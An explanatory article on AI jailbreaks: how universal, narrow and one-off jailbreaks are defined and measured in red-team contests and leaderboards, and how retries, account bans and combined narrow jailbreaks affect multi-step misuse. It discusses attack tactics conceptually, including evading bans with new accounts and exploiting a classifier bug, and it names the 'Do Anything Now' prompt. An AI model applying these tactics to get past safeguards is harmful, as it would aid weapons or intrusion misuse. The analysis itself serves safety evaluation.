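# Universal and one-off jailbreaks, and how reliable a jailbreak must be for multi-step misuse

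## What a jailbreak unlocks, and why the number of answers matters

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to get help that its safeguards should block, such as help making a chemical weapon or breaking into a company's network. Some jailbreaks yield one answer and then stop working, while a few work on most harmful requests in a whole field. One argument that has shaped how developers design and test their safeguards is that building a weapon or carrying out a long intrusion takes a great many answers, so a model that occasionally gives one is still fairly safe, and much safer than a model whose parameters anyone can download.

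Marta and Piet are two invented users of the same hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers and which people reach through a website or a programming interface. Marta has a chemistry question that the model refuses. She rewords it over several evenings, and on about the fortieth attempt she gets a page of detailed text. She then words her next question the same way, and the model refuses again. Piet has a block of text that he can paste in front of any question in the field, and the model answers nearly every time. Both have jailbroken the model, but if each has a project with a hundred open questions, Piet could get answers to nearly all of them, while Marta has a page of text on only one.

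### How developers protect a hosted model

One protection, refusal training, is built into the model. The developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests without being told to. Early chatbots had little other protection.

The developer runs classifiers alongside the model. These are separate AI models, usually smaller, that read what the user sends and what the model writes, and block what they score as harmful. In the design described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), one classifier checks the request and another scores the answer after each word fragment, so the system can cut an answer off mid-sentence. The classifiers are trained from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas, according to a 2025 post for general readers,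 also titled *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A language model turns the list into many sample conversations, which are used as training data. If somebody finds a new attack, the developer can amend the list and train the classifiers again.

Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes let harmful ones through, and the developer has to choose which error to prefer. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic chose to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the "safety margin". A user who makes one gets a notice, and a less capable model handles the request instead. This is a nuisance for honest users, and it also complicates counting jailbreaks, because a prompt that gets past the classifiers may unlock only answers to requests in the margin,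 which are of little use to an attacker.

Refusals and classifiers mostly deal with one exchange at a time, while monitoring covers many. The developer keeps logs, searches them afterwards for patterns of misuse, and can look more closely at a user who repeatedly sets off the classifiers. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to require 30 days' retention of customer data for this purpose. It concedes in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the change has somewhat hurt its relations with customers. The developer also requires users to have an account, which it can close, and can reserve the riskiest version of a model for customers it has vetted. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. These measures matter for Marta because her thirty-nine failed attempts are also logged.

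None of these layers is perfect alone, and in the same statement Anthropic says it suspects that no company can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak. Developers therefore combine the layers, a strategy known as defence in depth. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), from an expert group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as combining safeguards in training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring.

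"Safeguards" usually refers to all of the protections on an AI model, though some people use the word more narrowly. In the talk *Safeguards in 2025+*, the head of the safeguards team at the UK AI Security Institute uses it only for technical controls against attacks specific to AI, which excludes measures to prevent theft of a model's parameters. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, makes a more useful distinction here. Its *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) divides protections into those at the level of the model and those in the system around it.

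A model has open weights when its developer posts its weights, the numbers that training produces, for download. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on private machines, with no classifier in front of it, no account for the developer to close and no logs for the developer to see. The downloaded model still has its refusal training, but the new owner can remove the refusals by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on chosen examples. A person with a little skill in fine-tuning therefore doesn't need a jailbreak. In *Beyond the binary*, the Brussels think tank CFG stresses that nobody can contain such a model after release. Misuse also becomes harder to trace, according to the 2026 edition of Bengio's report, which IISD, a research institute for sustainable development, has summarised.

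### One-off, narrow and universal

Marta has a *one-off jailbreak*, which unlocks a single answer and does not carry over to other requests. A *narrow jailbreak* works repeatedly, but only for one kind of harmful request. For example, it might get the model to find a certain type of software flaw every time, but not to help with anything else an intruder needs. Piet has a *universal jailbreak*, one reusable method that unlocks most harmful requests in a domain. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI models, calls a universal jailbreak a "reusable key" and contrasts it with a "lucky one-off".

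FAR.AI takes "most" to mean more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, and other testers set different thresholds. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, uses a looser and in one way broader definition. It calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text works across many different requests, possibly in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a text from the first months of ChatGPT that users could attach to almost any forbidden question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content. Under this definition, anything that works for only one or a few prompts is nonuniversal, which puts Marta's lucky hit in the same class as a dependable but narrow tool. So a claim that a model has no universal jailbreak means little unless the reader knows which definition it uses.

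Jailbreaks also differ in what CNAS calls depth. A jailbreak may work for one question and its reply, throughout a long conversation, or while the model acts as an agent, carrying out a long task with software tools and little supervision. For an agent, an "answer" is a whole series of actions, so a method that unlocks every individual question in a field could still fail partway through an agent's task.

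Testers usually judge how much a jailbreak recovers by comparing its answers with those of the *unguarded model*, which is the same model with its safeguards switched off. Without this comparison, testers can mistake a vague paragraph about chemistry for a success. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by its classifiers. An automatic grader compared each answer contestants extracted with the output of an internal model without safeguards, and passed the answer only if the two shared enough detail.

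The most common statistic in this field, the *attack success rate*, has at least two meanings. It can be the share of attempts that get a harmful answer, or the share of harmful requests that are eventually answered. An attacker who asks ten forbidden questions fifty times each, and gets one answer to each question, has succeeded on all of the requests but only 2 per cent of the attempts. Published figures use both meanings. Anthropic has reported a rate per attempt, the share of 10,000 jailbreaking prompts that got through, while FAR.AI's threshold of three quarters is a share of requests. The *International AI Safety Report* gives a third kind of figure, the success rate for attackers who have ten attempts.

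*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with the model than with the other tools available, so it depends on those tools as much as on the model. Anthropic illustrates this in a draft scale for grading jailbreaks, using the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that found the flaw that month, when nothing else could, would have given an attacker a lot of uplift. Finding the same flaw today would give none, because every scanner already detects it.

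### What "reliable" can mean

People call a jailbreak reliable when the model answers, when the answer is correct, or when access lasts as long as the project. A jailbreak can easily meet one of these standards and fail another, and much of the confusion in debates about jailbreaks comes from switching between them.

Language models do not always give the same reply to the same input, so whether the model answers is partly a matter of chance. The journalist Kumari, in *Explained*, reports Microsoft's warning that a prompt which fails once may produce a different result when the user repeats or changes it. This helps an attacker who is willing to keep trying, but a prompt that worked on one question may also fail on the next, and someone with a hundred questions faces that risk with each one.

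A model that complies in full can still give bad instructions, either because it does not know the right ones or because the jailbreak has made its answers less accurate. Researchers call this loss of accuracy from the jailbreak the *jailbreak tax*. A novice usually has no way to notice a wrong step that an experienced chemist might catch. In Anthropic's public test, a grader told contestants at once whether an answer was any good. Anthropic points out that a real attacker would have to find out by following the instructions, which is slower and much harder. The company's draft scale also gives a technique a lower score for uplift if it produces a mixture of useful and useless outputs that only an expert could sort, since the attacker then has to supply the expertise that the model was supposed to replace.

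Finally, access has to continue until the work is done. Piet's block of text is very useful this week, but in four months the developer may have retrained the classifiers or closed his account, and he will have to start again with whatever answers he saved. Short tests give little evidence of how long access will last. In the 2025 contest, Anthropic left its classifiers unchanged to give participants a fixed target, whereas in ordinary service it would have watched for repeat offenders and patched the jailbreaks they found. By contrast, a copy of an open-weight model on a user's disk works the same in a year as on the day of the download, though better models may have overtaken it by then.

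### The argument

Sharma and colleagues give the best-known version of the argument, which concerns non-experts seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A more general version follows.

1. Serious misuse, such as making a weapon or carrying a long intrusion through to its end, needs many answers from the model.
2. One-off jailbreaks do not supply many answers dependably.
3. Therefore a closed model that people can only partly jailbreak is much safer than the same model released as unrestricted weights.

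Developers already rely on this reasoning. Anthropic said it aimed to keep jailbreaks of Fable 5 narrow, to make any universal ones very expensive to produce, and to catch successful attacks through monitoring. Under this strategy, attackers will still get some forbidden answers, so it makes sense only if a few such answers do limited harm.

Sometimes a few answers are enough for serious misuse. For example, a single answer could reveal an unknown, critical flaw in widely used software. Under Anthropic's draft scale, one output can be severe enough to require a response even if the jailbreak technique is narrow or unreliable. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an essay in AI Frontiers, likewise argues that limited jailbreaks are still dangerous when they target high-risk domains. A skilled attacker who has solved every other problem may also need only one answer. The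 number of answers needed for serious misuse therefore depends partly on who the attacker is and what they already know.

Narrow jailbreaks pose a different problem for the argument. They work reliably within their limits, so an attacker who collects several, each good for one part of a project, might cover the whole project without a universal jailbreak. The argument as stated is only about one-off jailbreaks. Its conclusion about every "partly jailbreakable" model follows only if we also assume that such collections are hard to assemble.

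The conclusion also assumes that a person who downloads the weights can run the model and get correct answers from it. Its practical value depends on which other models are available. FAR.AI observes that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others, so the weakest model within reach largely determines how safe everyone is. A closed model could be far safer than its own published weights, but the difference could still matter little if another model of similar ability answers freely.

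Different parts of this argument need different evidence. Past weapons programmes, trials in which people attempt the work with and without a model, and exercises that break an intrusion into its steps can help show whether serious misuse needs many answers. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a model's safeguards, helps show how dependably jailbreaks get answers, but mostly doesn't measure whether those answers are correct. Checking that requires comparing the jailbroken model's accuracy with that of the unguarded model. Judging how long access lasts requires knowing how quickly developers patch their classifiers and ban accounts. Even a thorough test of safeguards covers only the closed model, so testing the claim that it is "much safer" requires comparing what people get from a partly jailbroken model with what they get from downloaded weights, for the same task and at the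 same level of skill.

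## How universality is defined and tested

Testers disagree about how much of a field a jailbreak must unlock to count as universal. Sharma and colleagues require a method to work reliably on "the vast majority of queries in a specific domain" and to draw out detailed, specific information. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest of its model family, sets no such share and defines a universal jailbreak as one that can succeed across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who works at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, focuses on what an attacker can do with the method. Davies describes universal jailbreaks as recipes for consistently getting harmful and accurate information, enough to carry out a process that takes many exchanges with the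 model.

A jailbreak can count as universal under one of these definitions but not another. For example, a method that gets answers to six of the ten requests in a field, with mistakes in half of those answers, fits OpenAI's wording. But it probably falls short of a "vast majority", and it does not meet Davies's requirement of accuracy.

To test whether a jailbreak is universal, evaluators have to choose the requests, how good an answer must be, and how many requests one method must unlock. Changing any of these choices can turn a pass into a failure, even with the same model and attack.

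### Ten out of ten

Anthropic's best-known test ended before February 2025. It is now mainly of historical interest because its model and classifiers are long out of date, but later testers borrowed much of its design. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was protected by an early version of its classifiers, and Sharma and colleagues count 183 who took an active part over two months. All of them received the same ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they could use any technique. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single method that got the model to answer all ten.

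Sharma and colleagues graded the answers against those of the unguarded model. For each question, a language model wrote a rubric listing the items expected in a harmful answer, and an automatic grader gave points for the items it found. Under the looser of two criteria, an answer passed if it earned at least half as many points as the unguarded model's. Under the stricter criterion, the two answers had to be about equally detailed.

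Nobody succeeded under either criterion. No submission answered all ten questions at half detail, and at full detail no participant answered more than six.

Requiring answers to all ten questions is a stricter standard than the definition, which requires only the vast majority. A method that got half-detailed answers to nine questions would have failed, although most people would call nine in ten a vast majority. The result is stronger for fully detailed answers, because six in ten also falls short of the three-quarters threshold that FAR.AI uses. For answers with half the detail, the result shows only that nobody got answers to all ten questions.

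The usual figure for the effort, more than 3,000 hours, is the cautious end of an estimate from usage logs. The central estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90 per cent interval from 3,242 to 7,417. One submission looked like a universal jailbreak at first. Anthropic found that the classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more word fragments reach the participant after the flag. An attacker on a real service would use such a bug, so testing the classifier alone would miss part of the danger.

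In the public contest of February 2025, participants had seven days to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Sharma and colleagues, 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did after that. Anthropic judged only one of their methods universal. It called a second borderline because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer and rework the prompt considerably for some of the other questions. The other two also got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's criteria for universality. Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

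All four got detailed answers to all eight questions. The label "universal" describes how they got those answers, and therefore how easily they could have gotten an answer to a ninth question. An attacker who needed only those eight answers would have had no reason to prefer any of the four methods.

### Six of eight, or all eight

Anthropic's first classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to make each look harmless on its own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced them with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the request that prompted it. This was more robust but cost about 50 per cent more to run, so they built a two-stage version in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier.

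Red-teamers tried to get each system to answer eight questions, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the unguarded model's score. Cunningham and colleagues called a method a "high-risk vulnerability" if it produced answers that counted for more than five of the questions, and "universal" only if it did so for all eight.

| System | Messages from red-teamers | Methods that answered six or more | Methods that answered all eight |
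|---|---|---|---|
| Older classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |

Because six of eight is exactly 75 per cent, a tester who required answers to at least three quarters of the requests would report five universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, while Anthropic could report none. The last column may not even use the same standard throughout. For the first two systems, an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answer. For the two-stage version, the paper says only that no jailbreak answered everything at a level of detail "similar to" that of an unguarded model.

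The count of zero universal jailbreaks also covers only the bounty programme. In a footnote, the paper reports that expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The comparison between the two systems is uncertain because it rests on so few successful methods. Per thousand messages, red-teamers found high-risk methods about half as often with the exchange classifier as with the older system. But that means they found two in 226,000 messages, when the older system's rate would have produced about four, and the difference could easily be luck. The time needed also rose, from an average of 27 hours for the four universal methods against the older system to 100 hours against the exchange classifier, but the 100-hour figure comes from a single method.

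The older type of classifier let through four universal jailbreaks in this comparison, although nobody had found one in the two-month test. Part of the reason is probably that the early prototype also blocked a lot of harmless text. For the later comparison, Anthropic set its classifiers to refuse only about 0.1 per cent of a public collection of ordinary conversations, and a classifier that refuses less is easier to get past.

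The final system in the paper adds probes, which are classifiers that read the model's internal activity as it writes and need very little compute. In over 1,700 hours of attacks, no participant found a method that got the system to answer all eight questions in detail comparable to an undefended model's. This system had the lowest rate of high-risk vulnerabilities of any the team tested, and it flagged only 0.05 per cent of real traffic. Much of the early prototype's robustness came from refusals, so the final system's low refusal rate is as much of an advance as the absence of a universal jailbreak.

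### One prompt or several

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered outsiders $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that got GPT-5 to answer all ten of the bounty's biological and chemical questions. The prompt had to work from a fresh chat and without setting off moderation. The moderation condition excludes prompts that get the answers but also alert OpenAI, which in ordinary use could soon ban the attacker's account.

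OpenAI also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several different prompts. A test that looked only for a single prompt would miss these narrower jailbreaks, even though together they yield the same ten answers. The difference in prize money fits the view that one reusable prompt is more dangerous, since it would probably work on questions outside the list too.

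In July 2026, OpenAI turned its bounty programme for GPT-5.5 into an ongoing private one, starting with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It may pay smaller sums for partial successes.

Outsiders can learn little from these programmes about how robust the models are. Applicants whom OpenAI accepts sign a non-disclosure agreement, which for GPT-5 covered all prompts, answers and findings. Without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether a prize went unclaimed because the model withstood attacks or because few people tried. The essay in AI Frontiers, co-written by the head of FAR.AI, criticises developers for grading submissions themselves, often by rubrics researchers cannot see. It adds that a jailbreak one developer ranks as most severe may hardly interest another. Developers also have a motive to grade strictly, because each universal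 jailbreak they acknowledge is bad publicity. Some developers have begun work on shared severity scales, but so far only for cyber jailbreaks.

### Three quarters of a domain

In *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), FAR.AI tested models from four developers on the same harmful requests, so its results can be compared across developers, unlike those from a developer's own bounty. The test used 360 requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber). Half of the requests are technical and dangerous whatever reason the user gives. The other half are less technical but state a harmful aim plainly. A method that works on only one kind can succeed on at most half of the requests in a domain, so it cannot count as universal.

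The team assembled its own jailbreaks rather than holding a contest. It started with 67 building blocks, a few of its own and the rest from research papers, public code and online forums, and adapted them so that each could be used with any request. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,500 combinations, 1,000 drawn at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

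Even this was too many to try on every request, so the team worked in three stages:

1. Each combination faced eight requests per domain. It went forward in the domains where it worked on at least four.
2. It then faced 24 new requests in each remaining domain and had to work on at least half.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests in the domain. A combination that worked on at least 54, or 75 per cent, counted as a universal jailbreak.

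One domain was enough. A method that unlocked most cyber requests and nothing else therefore counted, which suits the purpose, since an intruder has no use for answers about nerve agents. (The report gives the threshold as "greater than" 75 per cent in one place and "at least" 75 per cent in another, so the status of a method that scored exactly 54 depends on the page.)

A small language model graded each response on whether it complied, stuck to the request, and contained at least half of the harmful items on a rubric. The rubrics came from the answers of a jailbroken open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whereas Anthropic's test used an unguarded model for comparison. FAR.AI's grading can identify answers that would be harmful from any model, but it cannot measure how much of the tested model's knowledge the jailbreak recovers. It also did not check whether the answers were correct.

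The results for the four newest models, from tests in June and July 2026, fall into two groups.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found |
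| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found |

More than three quarters of the red-teamer's combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. The older models Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 yielded none, and resembled their successors. The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attack would actually cost. Where the team found no universal jailbreaks, it calculated only a minimum cost, and the true cost could be far higher.

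Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws is strong evidence that they are rare among these combinations, but only weak evidence that none exist. The standard 95 per cent interval for zero in 1,000 reaches up to about 0.4 per cent, so as many as 400,000 of 100 million possible combinations could still work. Timm and colleagues therefore treat their test as a minimum standard, which a secure model should pass but an insecure one might too.

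The counts of successes are probably too low. Compared with human judgements of 600 responses, the automatic grader wrongly passed only 2.3 per cent of the failures but missed 23.6 per cent of the real successes. If it missed that share for every attack, a perfect attack, one that worked on all 72 requests, would score about 76 per cent and barely count as universal. In biology, where the grader missed about a third of the successes, even a perfect attack would fall short. The errors are unlikely to be so evenly spread, since a full and explicit answer is easier to recognise than a thin one. Still, there is reason for some caution about the report's encouraging finding that the number of expert-made universal jailbreaks in biology fell from ten for Grok 4.3 to none for Grok 4.5, because some that work well in practice could have missed the threshold through grader error.

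### Why an average cannot show universality

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming contests, gives the chance that a single attempt gets past a model's safeguards (a "break"). As of December 2026, the chance for requests about chemical weapons was 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. For requests about biological weapons, it was 2.9 per cent for Astra and 6.2 per cent for Neon.

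Its contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 people, who sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models. About 2.8 per cent of the messages led to a break. The rate for individual models ranged from 0.3 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4 per cent for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These are attack success rates per attempt. They help rank models and estimate how often an ordinary attacker succeeds, but a universal jailbreak could exist at any of these rates. A hypothetical example with FAR.AI's 360 requests shows why.

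Suppose two attacks each try every request once and each gets 72 harmful answers. Both have an average success rate of 20 per cent.

- Attack A gets 60 of its answers in cyber and three in each of the other four domains. It has unlocked 60 of the 72 cyber requests, or 83 per cent, so it is universal in cyber.
- Attack B gets 14 or 15 answers in every domain. It has unlocked about a fifth of each, so it is not universal anywhere.

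Attack A would be extremely useful to someone planning an intrusion, while attack B would leave most of their questions unanswered. The average alone would make the two attacks look equally dangerous. FAR.AI avoids this problem by scoring each domain separately instead of pooling the requests.

Averaging over many attackers loses even more information. In the November contest, 1,179 people produced 157,308 breaks, or about 133 each. The same total could come from a few participants reusing methods that worked or from many participants each having a long series of one-off successes. The overall rate would also hardly change if one person among thousands found a universal jailbreak on the last day and used it only a few times.

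### Two results for GPT-5.6 Sol

FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July 2026 and found no universal jailbreak in any domain. A few days earlier, OpenAI had reported that the UK AI Security Institute had found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of its testing to date. The Institute's red-teamers often needed only hours to develop one, and some of the jailbreaks let the model carry out long agentic tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing exploits for them. These findings come from OpenAI's summary of the Institute's work, but OpenAI had little reason to exaggerate them because they reflect badly on its own safeguards.

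The most important difference is probably that the Institute could adapt its attacks. It worked in rounds, in which it reported what it had found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the Institute attacked again. FAR.AI set all of its attacks in advance, including the follow-up messages, so it could not adjust them after a refusal. Timm and colleagues left out methods that search against the live model and adjust to its responses, because these were too expensive to run at that scale. They acknowledge that such methods can work particularly well on the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress.

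OpenAI also gave the Institute information that ordinary users lack: the exact wording of the policy that the safeguards enforce, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and immediate feedback on how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Red-teamers can use this to see which layer stopped them and how close they came, whereas a criminal with a normal account would see only that no answer had arrived.

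The amount of searching does not explain the different results. In the first stage alone, FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations on 40 requests, or 60,000 trials per model, far more than a person could type in a few hours. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks was larger still, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip. Yet the Institute's red-teamers found jailbreaks that OpenAI then had to fix.

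Timing might explain part of the difference. By the launch on 9 July, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks the Institute had reported, so FAR.AI attacked safeguards that OpenAI had already strengthened using the Institute's work.

The definitions differ too. FAR.AI counted a cyber jailbreak as universal only if it unlocked at least 54 of 72 requests in a chat. The system card doesn't give the share of requests that the Institute's jailbreaks unlocked, so some of them might have missed FAR.AI's threshold. But some kept working through long agentic tasks, which FAR.AI did not test.

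OpenAI sometimes uses "universal" loosely, to mean that the same text can be attached to any request, whether or not it usually gets through. It tested the best "universal jailbreak" from its automated search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that a model attempts as an agent. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0 per cent of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6 per cent without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced the model's abilities. With the safeguards on, the attacker solved only 10.0 per cent, and none after OpenAI added further protections. An attack that succeeds on a tenth of the tasks falls far short of FAR.AI's standard for universality.

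Tests of the earlier model GPT-5.5 help distinguish between these explanations. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model either, but the Institute developed one in six hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided for the test, including multi-step tasks. A jailbreak that works on every request meets any threshold, so a looser definition cannot explain the difference in results. OpenAI updated its safeguards afterwards, and a configuration problem kept the Institute from checking the final version, so FAR.AI may have tested a stronger system. If it did not, the most likely explanation is that the Institute's experts could learn from each failed attempt.

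FAR.AI's result is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol withstands ready-made attacks that someone could collect from the internet and combine, while the Institute's is good evidence that skilled red-teamers with inside information can jailbreak it. An experienced criminal with an ordinary account falls somewhere between these two kinds of attacker, and neither test measures how far such a person would get. OpenAI reports that the Institute expects further red-teaming to find similar jailbreaks.

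The AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that this time rose roughly 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. Because the Institute has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested, search time shows progress that a yes-or-no result would hide. Search time also depends on who is searching and what they can see, so a jailbreak that takes the Institute several hours to find could take someone else weeks, or they might never find it.

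## The arithmetic of needing many answers

Suppose a project needs n answers from a model, and each attempt to get one succeeds with probability p. The inputs below are illustrative, and n is 20 unless stated otherwise. Marta has to start afresh with every question, so her p is 0.03, close to the overall break rate in Gray Swan's November contest. Piet has his reusable block of text, so his p is 0.9.

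### One try for each answer

If each question gets a single try, and the tries succeed or fail independently of one another, the chance of getting every answer is

p^n

For Piet this is 0.9^20, or about 12 per cent, and for Marta it is practically zero. Piet would probably not finish, even though his method works nine times out of ten. To have an even chance of getting all 20 answers he would need p of about 0.966, and for 100 answers about 0.993. As a rule of thumb, an attacker has an even chance of getting all n answers when the failure rate per question is about 0.7/n.

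Hardly anyone with a serious project would give up on a question after one refusal, so the need for many answers is less protective than this calculation suggests.

### Retries

If Marta can try each question up to k times, she misses an answer only when all k attempts fail, which has a chance of (1 − p)^k. Her chance of getting every answer is then

(1 − (1 − p)^k)^n

With 100 tries per question, this comes to about 38 per cent, but it depends heavily on how many tries she is willing to make. With 50 tries per question she would finish less than 1 per cent of the time, and with 200 about 96 per cent.

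Retries also make the number of answers matter much less. To have an even chance of getting all 20 answers, Marta needs about 111 tries per question. For 100 answers she needs about 164, so a project five times as long takes only about 50% more tries per question.

If Marta never gives up, she eventually gets all her answers. Each answer takes 1/p attempts on average, where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, so a project that needs n answers takes an average of n/p attempts. That is about 667 attempts for Marta and 22 for Piet. At two minutes an attempt, Marta needs about 22 hours.

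*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer could turn this kind of effort into an estimate of risk. The developer first estimates the existing risk from how long novices take to cause a given harm and how willing they are to spend that time. The developer then estimates the risk once the model is available, using tests of how long people must search for holes in the model's safeguards. The difference is the risk the model adds. Spending 22 hours rewording questions might deter someone who is merely curious, but it would be a small part of the work for anyone prepared to spend months on a weapon.

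### When failures are watched

Now suppose that each failed attempt has a chance d of ending the attacker's access for good. An attempt can produce an answer, with chance p, or a ban, with chance (1 − p)d. Otherwise it fails without consequences and the attacker tries again. So the attacker gets a given answer if it arrives before a ban does, and the chance of getting all n answers is

(p / (p + (1 − p)d))^n

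With d = 0.01, Marta's chance falls to about 0.4 per cent, while Piet's is 98 per cent. Over the whole project, she fails about 647 times and he fails about twice.

| Chance p that an attempt works | All 20 answers if d = 0.001 | If d = 0.01 | If d = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 53% | 0.4% | practically 0 |
| 0.3 | 95% | 63% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 98% | 90% |

Retries can therefore make up for an unreliable jailbreak, but they take time and add to the risk of detection. A universal jailbreak mainly saves the attacker time when nobody watches for failures, but it may be the only way to finish when each failure carries some risk. The middle row of the table shows that a method that fails on most attempts can still be dangerous, as long as bans are rare.

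The risk of a ban also hinders long projects much more than short ones. With d = 0.01, Marta would get a single answer 76 per cent of the time and five answers 25 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that only failures lead to bans, but a developer who searches the logs may also find attempts that succeeded. If each answer carried a 1 per cent risk of a ban, Piet's chance would fall from 98 to about 81 per cent. The formula also assumes that d is constant, but a reviewer is more likely to act on a user's fiftieth suspicious request than on the first, so Marta's position is worse than the table shows.

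However, an attacker may be able to replace a banned account. If Marta saves her answers and continues from a new account after each ban, she loses six or seven accounts on average before she finishes. With five spare accounts she would finish about 40 per cent of the time, and with ten, about 91 per cent. The figure of 0.4 per cent applies only if the first ban is final, so much of the protection depends on how hard it is to get another account.

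### The same average can give very different results

All three formulas treat attempts as independent, with the same chance of success every time. Real jailbreaks depart from this in ways that can help or hurt the attacker. Imagine three methods that each answer 90 per cent of questions on average:

- One succeeds at random, so it gets all 20 answers 12 per cent of the time.
- One relies on a blind spot in the classifier. There is a 90 per cent chance that the blind spot exists, and if it does, the method works on everything. It gets all 20 answers 90 per cent of the time.
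- One always works on 18 of the 20 questions and never on the other two, so it never gets all 20.

More generally, the average chance of finishing is higher than p^n if the chance of success varies between methods but is the same for every question, and lower if it varies between questions.

A universal jailbreak is probably more like the blind-spot method than the random one. If it gets past the safeguards on one question, it is likely to get past them on the next, so p^n understates the attacker's chance of getting all n answers. But a single patch that closes the blind spot can cut off all the remaining answers.

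Some questions are also harder to get answered than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models each question's chance of being answered on a single try with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of questions still unanswered after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α is one of the distribution's two parameters. When many questions have a chance close to zero, α is small and the last answers take a very large number of tries.

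One simulation by Feng and colleagues uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, which gives an average chance of about 9 per cent per try. If every request had exactly that chance, an attacker with 100 tries per request would get all 20 answers 99.9 per cent of the time. With the chances varying as they do in the simulation, 100 tries would leave about a quarter of requests unanswered, and the chance of getting answers to 20 randomly chosen requests would be about 0.2 per cent. The parameters are only an example, but the model seems to describe real attacks fairly well. From 100 tries per request, they predicted success rates after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points.

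They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, had a lower success rate than another with a single try but a higher one with 15. This difference matters for long projects, such as a hypothetical one that needs 20 answers. Suppose attack A always works on 30 per cent of requests and never on the rest, while attack B has a 5 per cent chance on every request. On a single try, A is six times as successful. With 100 tries per question, B gets all 20 answers about 89 per cent of the time, while A practically never does. A developer who ranked the attacks by single tries would fix the wrong one first, at least if failed tries have no consequences for the attacker.

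### Several narrow jailbreaks

An attacker can use different methods for different questions. Suppose a narrow jailbreak works on 40 per cent of the questions in a field and never on the others. The chance that it works on all 20 questions in a project is about one in 90 million. But if the attacker has ten such jailbreaks, and each fails independently of the others, all ten fail on only 0.6 per cent of questions. The attacker then has an 89 per cent chance of getting answers to all 20.

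None of the ten methods would count as universal by FAR.AI's threshold, but together they give the attacker most of what a universal jailbreak offers. The attacker is somewhat more exposed, because finding out which method works on which question would cause about 30 failures over the project, compared with two for Piet and 647 for Marta.

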